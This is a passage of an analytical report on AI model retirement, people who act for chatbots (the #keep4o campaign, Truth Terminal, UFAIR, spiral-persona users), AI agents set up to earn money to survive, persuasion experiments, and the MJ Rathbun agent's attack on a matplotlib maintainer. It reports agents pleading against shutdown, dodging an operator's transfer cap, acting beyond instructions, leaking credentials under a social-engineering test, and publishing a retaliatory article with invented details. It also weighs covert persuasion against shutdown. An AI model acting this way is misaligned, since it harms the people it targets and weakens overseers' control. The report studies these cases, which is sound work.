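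The GPT-4o case suggests that the problem can begin before anybody is convinced that an AI is conscious. Although many #keep4o posters wrote of a soul or a death, only 12% of the posts with demands in Wu's sample concerned rights and welfare, a category that includes the rights of users as well as those of AI. (The next case, Truth Terminal, involves organised advocacy for AI rights.) A user who thinks of GPT-4o as software can still resent losing it. Suleyman also wants companies to restrain the warmth that attracts customers. That warmth helped ChatGPT to grow, and OpenAI restored some of it after customers complained that it was missing.

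Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to make retirement less final. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the possibility that models have welfare, and safety tests in which Claude models behaved badly when faced with replacement.

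Preserving the weights makes a mistaken retirement reversible, so retiring a model is less risky for those who make the decision. It may also comfort people who see deletion as a kind of death. It does much less for people who want to keep talking to the model, because a stored model isn't running. In Wu's sample, only 4% of the posts with demands asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, compared with 42% that asked for access. Anthropic acknowledged the gap between preserving models and keeping them available, and explained that the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

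Anthropic's interviews with models before retirement could either ease or strengthen users' resistance. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic published guidance for them in response. A later model might ask to stay in service. Anthropic could refuse, but if it published the request, users could quote it in a petition to keep the model.

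## Truth Terminal: a chatbot with money and human trustees

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, has a non-profit foundation to look after it and a council of people to act on its behalf, whereas the people who defended GPT-4o were customers with no formal duty to it. Truth Terminal also has cryptocurrency that was worth tens of millions of dollars on paper in early 2025. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, says he wants it to become independent, but for now people control both its posts and its money.

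### How the bot came by its money

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In 2024 he had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other endlessly, and in one conversation they produced a mock religion about "goatse", a shock image from the early internet. Pirate Wires reports that he then trained a new model on his own chats with Claude, hoping to make a thoughtful copy of himself. A coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, such as one for goatse memes. The resulting model told crude jokes, kept returning to goatse and wrote that it did not want to be deleted.

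Ayrey gave the model an account on X in mid-2024. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, soon took an interest, and he and the bot discussed a grant in public posts. The bot asked for a new processor, further training and financial security. dev.ua's *An AI bot from New Zealand became a crypto millionaire*, which summarises a BBC report, adds that it asked for a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen checked with Ayrey that the bot was autonomous, then sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot also pitched him a token that would be available only to people who had interacted with the bot enough. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, users promptly began replying to the bot, hoping to qualify.

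On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), the token that made the bot famous. GOAT was a new memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention, and its name came from the bot's own posts. The bot endorsed the coin, and Ayrey let the endorsement go out. According to The Information, he had not prompted it. Within ten days GOAT's total market value passed $500 million, and it later reached $1.3 billion.

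Very little of that belonged to the bot. Its holdings came mostly from fans and scammers who created thousands of other memecoins and sent it some, hoping the association would raise the coins' price.

### What the holdings were worth

In mid-October 2024 the Daily Dot put the bot's wallet at nearly half a million dollars, and Blockworks put it slightly above that. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), reports that the wallet passed $1 million on 20 October. By late January 2025 it held more than 500 kinds of memecoin worth about $43 million, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. dev.ua gives the 2025 peak as both $50 million and $66 million without explaining the difference.

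These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price, which would fall if anyone tried to sell many at once. More than $25 million of the $43 million was in one donated token, BORI. Vasileva thought selling the gifts would more or less kill the projects behind them.

Some of the bot's tokens did sell, though. On 21 January 2025 an anonymous buyer privately bought 15 million Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts. They were worth about $22 million at the market price, although a buyer of so many may have paid less. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would move the market, and that part of the proceeds was used to buy more GOAT.

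Published valuations seem to stop in 2025, so the value of the holdings in 2026 is unclear. The older figures are a poor guide because GOAT's price could rise or fall by a third in a day.

### Who controls the posts and the money

The arrangement, as Ayrey and the press have described it, works as follows:

1. The bot drafts posts. Ayrey's software lets it operate a computer, where it can browse the web, read its feed on X and write replies.
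2. Ayrey decides what to publish. dev.ua reports that the bot cannot post without him. A note that X users attached to a post in October 2024, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), likewise says that the bot writes the material and Ayrey curates and posts it.
3. People hold the keys, the secret codes that move cryptocurrency. In October 2024 Ayrey managed the wallet himself and promised to transfer it to a legal entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Since early 2025 a non-profit foundation, the Truth Collective, has held the wallets and the intellectual property. ChainCatcher reports that Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the assets before they accepted the offer for the Fartcoin.
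4. The council represents the bot. CoinGape reports that Ayrey chose "highly ethical humans" to be its agents and advocates. The foundation can hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips, and its human custodians help the bot to enter into contracts.
5. The foundation is meant to be temporary. In a statement that Coinlive quotes, Ayrey compares it to guardianship and says that the bot should eventually be a sovereign entity, subject only to its own expectations. The foundation would manage the assets until AI systems can legally own property and pay taxes.

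The law may move toward letting AI systems own property, and a later case study covers Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents. But a right to own property would not by itself make Truth Terminal independent. If Ayrey still chose which of its outputs to act on, he would decide which ones counted as the owner's instructions.

### Who could switch it off

| Who | What they could do | What they would lose |
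|---|---|---|
| Ayrey | Stop running the model, or stop approving its posts | His best-known work, publicity for his research lab, and probably some of the value of any GOAT he owns |
| The foundation and its council | Stop paying for staff and equipment, and perhaps forbid use of the intellectual property | The foundation's reason to exist |
| X | Suspend the account | One account with about 250,000 followers |
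| A hosting company, if the model runs on rented computers | End the contract | One customer |

Meta, which developed the Llama model underlying the bot, is not in the table because it released the model for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. People who own GOAT or Fartcoin cannot switch the bot off either, but they could lose money if someone else did. In January 2025, small investors in Fartcoin had about $1 billion in paper gains, according to Vasileva, so shutting the bot down then would have brought Ayrey many angry messages.

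None of these losses looks large enough to prevent a shutdown. X could end the bot's public presence in minutes by suspending its account, and would lose little. Ayrey has more to lose, and the foundation he set up may have made the decision harder. Its stated mission is to protect the bot from interference, so council members who took that mission seriously might object if he wanted to close the project. The tokens would survive a shutdown, and whoever received them might gain from it.

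### Whether the influence is the bot's own

Ayrey told Zarinah Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". His efforts for it involved a foundation, a council and lawyers. The bot's writing also seems to have mattered, since it had proposed a token months before GOAT existed and supplied GOAT's name.

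A sceptic would answer that Ayrey and the token traders used the bot as a character. When novelists say that a character took over the book, nobody concludes that the character wrote it. Lazar placed the project somewhere between performance art, experimental alignment research and a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which people talk up an asset to sell it. Traders also learned to steer the bot. It once posted about a token because an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

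Ayrey's role in choosing the text strengthens the sceptic's case. He told Agnew that he works through branching continuations, selecting the ones he finds interesting and generating more from there. Suppose the model offers three continuations at each of five points. The public then sees one of 243 (3⁵) possible texts. The bot wrote every word of it, but if Ayrey prefers posts about escaping, the bot will seem to followers to be plotting an escape, even if most of the drafts were about something else.

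In the conflicts Pirate Wires reports between the bot's output and Ayrey's wishes, Ayrey prevailed. He does not let the bot post certain things, and when its dealings with crypto accounts became excessive, he built a filter to reduce them. So the sceptic is right about control. The bot has influence in the weaker sense that its words, like a popular cartoon's, gave people ideas that they acted on.

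A foundation can make a bot harder to switch off, regardless of who thought of creating the foundation. Still, it would be a stretch to say that Truth Terminal sought to become harder to switch off. It did ask for money and object to deletion, but a person who enjoyed those messages chose to publish them.

### The United Foundation of AI Rights

Some people speak for chatbots that own nothing. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) in December 2024 after conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o (Crouse, 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). The group said it consisted of three humans and seven AIs and began at the AIs' request, a description that Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* repeats. Samadi called his chatbot Maya, and it wrote many of the group's blog posts, in whole or in part.

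Maya told The Guardian, in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*, that one of UFAIR's goals was to protect "beings like me from deletion, denial and forced obedience". The group claims only that some AI system might be conscious, not that all of them are.

There is little doubt that UFAIR exists and that Samadi campaigns for it. Its reach is harder to judge, because the claim that it works in more than 15 countries comes from its own notice (UFAIR, 2025). The evidence that chatbots started the group is weak. Samadi and Maya were calling each other "darling" and "sugar" before they discussed AI welfare, and a model with GPT-4o's tendency to agree would probably have encouraged any project that excited him. A full transcript might show who raised the idea, but not whether Maya would have proposed it to a user who had no interest in it.

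UFAIR has not visibly made any model harder to retire, either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a far larger campaign by the model's users.

### Users who post for chatbot personas

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a looser and much larger group of people. She read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found users who posted on behalf of personas, the characters a chatbot adopts in conversation. The personas claimed to be self-aware, and she named them Spiral Personas because they wrote so often about spirals.

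The cases tended to follow the same pattern. From April 2025, a user, nearly always of GPT-4o, would report that the chatbot had "awakened". In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", a prompt that someone had shared to awaken chatbots. The user then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. After that, the user took up a project, such as spreading more seeds, campaigning for AI rights or making "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it later. By midsummer, some accounts posted almost nothing but the chatbot's text.

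Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona. If spores work as well, a persona could in a sense outlast the model it came from. That would make retiring the model less effective, although it might also comfort users who would otherwise oppose its retirement.

In the discussion below the post, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even 19,000 cases would make the phenomenon rare, at one in 10,000 of the 190 million people who, by the figure she uses, talked to ChatGPT each day.

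Her evidence shows what these users did much better than it shows why. She went looking for strange accounts and had no comparison group, so the risk factors she names, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, are impressions. The personas were strikingly similar, but the users were mostly talking to the same model and could read one another's posts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a shorter version of her account, starts from the question of what AIs were manipulating people into doing, which assumes that they were manipulating people.

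Lopez reserves the word "parasitic" for personas that harm their users as well as spreading. She does not mean it to imply intent, and points out that biological parasites usually intend nothing. Suppose that chatbots produce thousands of personas and a few happen to suggest that users post the personas' words online. Those few will reach new users, who will copy them, and they will become common without any persona having planned it. Lopez thinks something like this is the most likely explanation, though she takes seriously the possibility that some personas act deliberately. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, mildly criticizes earlier talk of parasites for being descriptive, and asks what the idea predicts.

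One reader of Lopez's post thought the comparison missed the obvious explanation that the users believe what the personas tell them. The reader argued that someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble will naturally pass on its messages out of altruism, however misguided. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the chatbots had also given these users an inflated sense of their own importance. Both motives would make a user resist a model's retirement, which would mean losing both a friend and a special role.

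Lopez at first attributed GPT-4o's return in August 2025 to luck. She later became less sure, and warned that future models will have learned that such a campaign can succeed. Her suspicion about GPT-4o is weakly supported, because users had plenty of reasons of their own to want the model back. Her warning is better supported, because accounts of the campaign are all over the internet and developers train new models on internet text.

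### Whether a representative serves the AI or uses it

A human guardian manages property for a child, or for an adult who cannot manage it themselves. Other people can usually find out how the ward is doing, and a guardian who takes the property risks going to court. Ayrey borrows the word "guardianship", but outsiders have much less to go on in his case. They learn what the bot supposedly wants from text selected by Ayrey, who also trained the bot. CoinGape reports that the council members would also serve as "training data". The people who carry out the bot's wishes would therefore help shape them, which would make it easy to follow those wishes faithfully.

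Ayrey also has his own financial interests. In October 2024 he held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, and said he would not sell yet. Coinlive reported that GOAT rose 31% in a day, to about $0.36, on news of the foundation. If he still held all his tokens, their value rose by about $100,000. The foundation may also have spared him a large tax bill, since Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to the bot without leaving him liable for tax on their paper value.

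According to Pirate Wires, the bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. A trustee who was only out for himself could have accepted and said that he was respecting the bot's wishes, and nothing suggests that Ayrey did. He probably both serves the bot and uses it, as a manager does with a pop star, but the bot, unlike a pop star, can't find another manager.

The users Lopez describes are harder to suspect of exploitation, because they gave up their old interests and posted in forums that kept removing their messages, apparently for no money. If anyone was being used, it was more likely the users. But their sincerity does not make them accurate representatives, because a persona that one user coaxed out over months may express wishes that the same model would never express to anyone else.

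In principle, someone with no stake in the answer could test the model by questioning it many times, in conversations that do not hint at a preferred reply, and publishing all of its output. If the same requests appeared each time, the model's representative would at least be reporting a stable pattern in that output. Ayrey and the foundation would have to allow such a test of Truth Terminal.

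## AI agents that asked strangers for money to keep running

Truth Terminal's donations came from people who found the bot funny or hoped to profit from it. In 2026 other AI agents asked for money from people who had never heard of them, and some said they would stop running without it. Many of these agents ran on iLands, a platform that opened in July. An earlier one, Cass, belonged to the mathematician Hannah Fry. People had set up both Cass and the iLands agents so that they had to earn money to keep running, but almost nobody paid them.

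### The iLands emails

Kaixin Tang's start-up, PawLogic, runs iLands. Customers use its app to create AI agents that look for work, hire one another and keep their earnings. An agent spends tokens, the platform's unit of account, whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. Several of the agents had emailed Smith (2026), a journalist, who shared on Mastodon a post by Tang explaining the system. A thousand tokens buy about $1 of computing. A new agent gets 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average. It can therefore run for 13 to 43 days before it needs an income or a top-up from its owner.

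Tang called the tokens "basically metabolism". An agent that runs out of them enters a dormant state called Deep Rest, which Tang described as recoverable. According to *iLands launches* (2026), PawLogic's press release for the opening, a dormant agent keeps its records and possessions. When Tang wrote the post, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant.

Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen emails in three days from AI agents offering research for about $25 a time. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, counted roughly 40 in a week. Nearly all of them opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. However the agents chose their recipients, Sebo was unusually likely to care whether an AI keeps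 running.

Some agents said explicitly that they needed money to keep running. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent named Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Yun wrote that every action drained its budget, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me". Tangermann's headline also accuses some agents of pretending to be children, and the example is Yun's profile picture, which looks like a preteen child. Whoever chose the picture may have wanted sympathy, but the subject line of the emails identified the sender as an AI agent.

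Other agents subject to the same rule sent ordinary sales pitches. Jay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* reproduces one that offered a software company a research brief for $20. The agent disclosed that it was an AI, promised not to follow up and didn't mention its own finances.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. In the earlier post he had also said that the company did not invent token scarcity, since computing costs money. Both statements can be true, but PawLogic still created the threat of suspension. It chose to give each agent its own balance and to suspend the agent when the balance ran out, and with that design nobody needed to order the emails. ChatGPT costs money to run too, but OpenAI pays the bill and ChatGPT has no balance of its own that could run out.

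### What the iLands agents earned

The platform had 77,508 active agents by late October, according to iLands' home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*. The page also advertises a few successes. A singer called Miya licensed two songs for $100, a novelist found its first paying reader, and an agent called Pip emailed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a paid commission. Shevlin writes about AI consciousness, so he was not a typical stranger. An agent built at Stanford had already emailed him in February with questions about one of his papers, according to Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*.

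Failures are easier to find than successes. *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) collects emails from agents that had stopped trying to sell research and were trying to sell stories about their own failure. One asked $600 for an article about working for 78 days and earning nothing. Another had made one sale, to its own creator. The emails may exaggerate how badly the agents were doing, since failure was now what they were selling. But the company's own list of successes is short and the sums are small, which also suggests the agents did badly.

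The agents did not need to sell much to keep running. At 1,000 tokens to the dollar, a $20 sale would run an average agent for 87 days. If it sent ten emails a day, one buyer in every 870 recipients would keep it going indefinitely. Without PawLogic, which was covering much of the cost of computing, it would have needed more sales. Ordinary advertisers get by on similar response rates, but they don't share a return address with tens of thousands of competitors. After the complaints, iLands added a link that let recipients block every agent on the platform at once, so one agent's irritating email could lose a reader for all the others.

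In December Koebler was still getting several emails a day, including one from an agent with 601 tokens left, worth about 60 cents. When Koebler asked the company for comment, its founder, Tang, looked up the agents that had contacted Koebler and brought some that had run out of money back online, so he could evidently restart them whenever he chose.

### Cass and the mug shop

Fry and Brendan Maginnis, who runs a software company, built Cass with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) dates her video about Cass to May, two months before iLands opened. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), the team gave Cass email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks.

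Cass tended to do more than it was asked. When it was told to report a pothole in Greenwich, it complained to the council and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. When it was told to buy 50 paperclips, it ran up more than $100 in computing costs and failed to get past the shop's checks for bots. It did better at setting up a business, designing a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opening an online shop, although nobody had shown it how.

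Fry's team then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass sent many messages and posts, and pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London. It also emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be gone after the deadline. Cass had not sold a mug by the deadline, and Fry said it never made any money.

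In a separate test, Fry joined the team's group chat from another phone number, posing as an engineer called George. The team had warned Cass not to tell George anything sensitive. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

### What a survival rule can show

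The agents' designers had made earning money the task and shutdown the penalty for failing. An agent would therefore have asked people for money whether or not it wanted to survive, so the emails are little evidence of such a wish. Similarly, a chess program protects its king because losing it ends the game, and this doesn't show that the program cares about the king.

Varying the penalty would give better evidence. A researcher could give identical agents the same shop and deadline, then tell some that failure meant deletion, tell others that it meant a small fine for their owner, and tell the rest nothing. If the first group took much bigger risks than the second, that would suggest that deletion mattered more to them than an ordinary penalty. Fry's team introduced the deadline and the threat together, so even comparing Cass before and after cannot separate their effects.

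The deadline alone may have been enough. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message from an agent whose operator had given it $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It too wrote to a stranger, although its stated goal was a sum of money and not its own survival. (Models that threatened people to avoid replacement, with no instruction to survive, are the subject of a later case.)

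The two cases are much better evidence of what agents do once somebody has made survival a goal. This matters because giving an agent that goal takes only one sentence or one line in a pricing scheme. The agents looked for sympathetic people and journalists, and many kept writing after weeks without a reply. According to PawLogic's press release, some agents in a three-week trial formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue members close to dormancy and appointed a spokesperson. When the company capped daily transfers, Sanctuary recorded what its members owed one another and settled the debts later. PawLogic says that nobody scripted any of this, but it was promoting a product, so its account calls for some caution. If the account is accurate, the agents kept helping one another despite a limit imposed by their operator.

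The goal also made Cass easier to manipulate. It gave its passwords to someone it had been told to distrust, apparently to save its memory. Anyone who can convincingly threaten such an agent, including people who want to shut it down, can steer it.

PawLogic's plans could make the agents' motives harder to determine. So far the agents adapt only through their memories and plans, while the models stay the same. The company eventually intends to retrain the models on what happened to the agents, including whether anyone paid. If pleading emails earn slightly more than plain ones, this training will favour pleading, much as users' preferences favoured flattery in GPT-4o. A later model might then plead for its survival even on a platform with no survival rule.

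### AI against professional fundraisers

AI systems can be very good at raising money in better conditions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on persuasion, the last of which used real donations. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their rival was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

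The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people recruited online to a text conversation with the AI (1,528), with a canvasser (1,019) or, as a control, with an AI that discussed something neutral (341). They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI was therefore just over three times as effective, up from nearly three times in the June version of the paper. This multiple is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much more certain. It came partly from more people giving, but more from larger gifts.

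The volume of text may explain much of the AI's advantage. In the earlier experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

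An agent that sends cold emails has few of these advantages:

| | Fundraising experiment | iLands emails |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Paid participants, typically ten minutes of conversation | One unrequested email |
| Amount | Up to £1 | Usually $20 or more |
| Whose money | A bonus the researchers had just provided | The recipient's own |
| Who benefits | A well-known children's charity | The agent |
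| Disclosure | Participants did not know whether they faced an AI | The emails said so |

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that subjects in persuasion tests give up almost nothing also applies here. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test an AI asking for money for itself, which might attract pity or irritation. The effect faded too. When they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had any detectable influence on how much people donated. An agent with running costs needs a steady income, so it would have to keep finding new donors or persuade the old ones again.

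### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An AI system might do better to win people's support without asking for anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions without their noticing during everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

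1. One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
2. A second group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
3. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On the finer scale, which combined three questions, the covert chatbot's effect was just distinguishable from zero.

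The first obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and used prompts to encourage people to discuss money. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07. Missed exposure therefore accounts for about a factor of two in a tenfold gap.

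The other factor of five must come from what happened when the subject did arise. The covert chatbot's remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and were asides in a discussion of something else. Timing probably matters too, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though this comparison was not randomised. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that an AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so the 21 points would presumably shrink too.

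The study favoured the covert chatbot in some ways, because Velez and colleagues picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to keep chatting. The chatbot was also at a disadvantage because the instructions were deliberately mild, the researchers did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study.

### Winning support unnoticed

An AI system that tried to turn the public against its own shutdown would face the same trade-off. A long, open argument can change minds, but everyone can see it. Passing remarks are easier to hide, but they achieve little and don't go entirely unnoticed. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary group did and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though it used the chatbot just as much during the study.

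Developers might notice as well as users, because a chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, and its developer can usually read that. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. A system acting against its developer's wishes also could not redesign the service to create more openings, as the researchers did.

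However, announcing a model's retirement would give it an opportunity to persuade users without any redesign. Users rarely have a reason to discuss a model's future, but many will ask the model about it after the announcement. Those conversations could be long and focused on the subject, and AI persuades best under those conditions. The developer can prepare by testing how the model answers such questions before the announcement.

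Both experiments measured averages, which may be the wrong measure here. GPT-4o returned in August 2025 because a minority of users complained loudly, while most ChatGPT users may have had no opinion. If a chatbot turned 1% of people into devoted campaigners and left the rest unmoved, the average would barely change. Neither study tested whether an AI can do that deliberately. The people most likely to become campaigners already know the system, but the fundraising experiment and the iLands emails both relied on strangers. One of the agents that wrote to Koebler kept a public ledger of its income, in which every token came from its owner.

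## An AI agent that attacked a software maintainer's reputation

People who received begging emails from iLands agents could delete them. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who volunteers for the software project matplotlib, had more trouble with an agent named MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 he turned down code it had offered, and by the next day it had published an article calling him prejudiced and insecure. Shambaugh could not shut the agent down and could only keep its code out of one project. But that was also a decision about what an AI system may do, and the article made the decision harder on him personally.

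### The request and the article

Matplotlib is software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to it on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, so a bad change can reach many users.

On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing a function with a faster equivalent. According to a copy of the proposal in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the change would, in the better case, cut an operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a saving of 36%. A program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second. Shambaugh had already found the improvement, measured it and written up the solution, which took him longer than making the change would have. He left the change for a new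 programmer to make as a way of learning.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes closing the request as routine. Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood each change, and the account's website made clear that the account belonged to an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the framework that Hannah Fry's team used for Cass.

The agent replied on GitHub, "Judge the code, not the coder", and linked to its article of about 1,100 words. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and it speculated that he feared being replaced. It called his decision discrimination, used personal information from elsewhere on the web and made up some details. In a second post it listed what it had learned, including that a contributor's history can be used against them and that one should "fight back". It later apologised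 and kept offering code to other projects.

### How an article can put pressure on a decision

A maintainer is a gatekeeper, someone whose approval others need. Refusing a poor contribution benefits everyone who uses the software, but any blame for the refusal falls on the maintainer. Like the freight company in the earlier example, maintainers under attack can protect themselves by letting other people bear most of the harm, in this case from bad code.

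Even rare attacks can have this effect. Suppose that refusing a request takes a maintainer two minutes, and that one refusal in a hundred leads to an article that takes 20 hours to deal with. The average refusal then takes 14 minutes, seven times as long. These figures are invented, but Shambaugh did spend hours on his first public reply, and an agent can write an article in minutes. Other maintainers who hear about the case may make the same calculation, even if they never encounter such an agent.

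MJ Rathbun's article differed from blackmail, which AI models attempted in an experiment by Anthropic. A blackmailer offers to stay silent in return for something, but this agent published straight away, so it could no longer offer that. Shambaugh might still have given in to placate the article's readers, or his colleagues might have been worried enough to overrule him. He has described the article both as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software and as retaliation. Retaliation can't change the decision that provoked it, but it may make similar decisions harder in future.

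The harm to the target depends heavily on what readers believe. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where somebody had linked directly to the agent's article, and less where people had read his own post or the full discussion on GitHub. His estimate is a rough impression, and people who follow a link to an AI agent's blog may already be more sympathetic to AI agents. But many readers plausibly accepted whichever version they saw first, because checking every claim would have taken far longer than reading the article.

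Shambaugh also worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to assess his job application, and that the chatbot might find the article and repeat it. Within days, another AI tool had spread false information about him, though this time nobody had meant to harm him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. Its reporter had used AI, and Shambaugh guesses that the tool invented the quotations because his website blocks AI programs from reading it. Ars Technica retracted the story and the reporter apologised.

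### Whether a person was behind it

About six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh then set out three explanations of how the article came about, with his own odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some evidence for it | Some evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without being told to | 75% | The research and writing happened too fast for a person, and the operator denies ordering it | The operator has a reason to play down their own part, and has released no activity logs |
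| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, and somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story spreading | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll |
| A person wrote it while pretending to be an AI | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and by one estimate humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | The agent's posts read like AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice |

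Shambaugh thought opportunists unconnected with the operator had probably created the cryptocurrency. Fans and hangers-on of the bot Truth Terminal had done much the same.

The best evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's word is the account's GitHub activity. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. A person would have needed sleep, so this is strong evidence against a human doing all the work by hand. It is much weaker evidence against the operator having ordered the article, since an order takes only seconds to type. In a March interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh acknowledged that the article had taken only an hour or two and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

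The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they did not order the article or read it before it was published, and that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally.

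Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era* judges the statement genuine because whoever posted it had access to the agent's GitHub account. That is good evidence that the writer ran the agent, but it doesn't show that they told the truth about it. In the statement's favour, someone inventing an excuse might have chosen a more flattering one, since the operator admits to having let an agent interact with strangers while barely looking at what it did.

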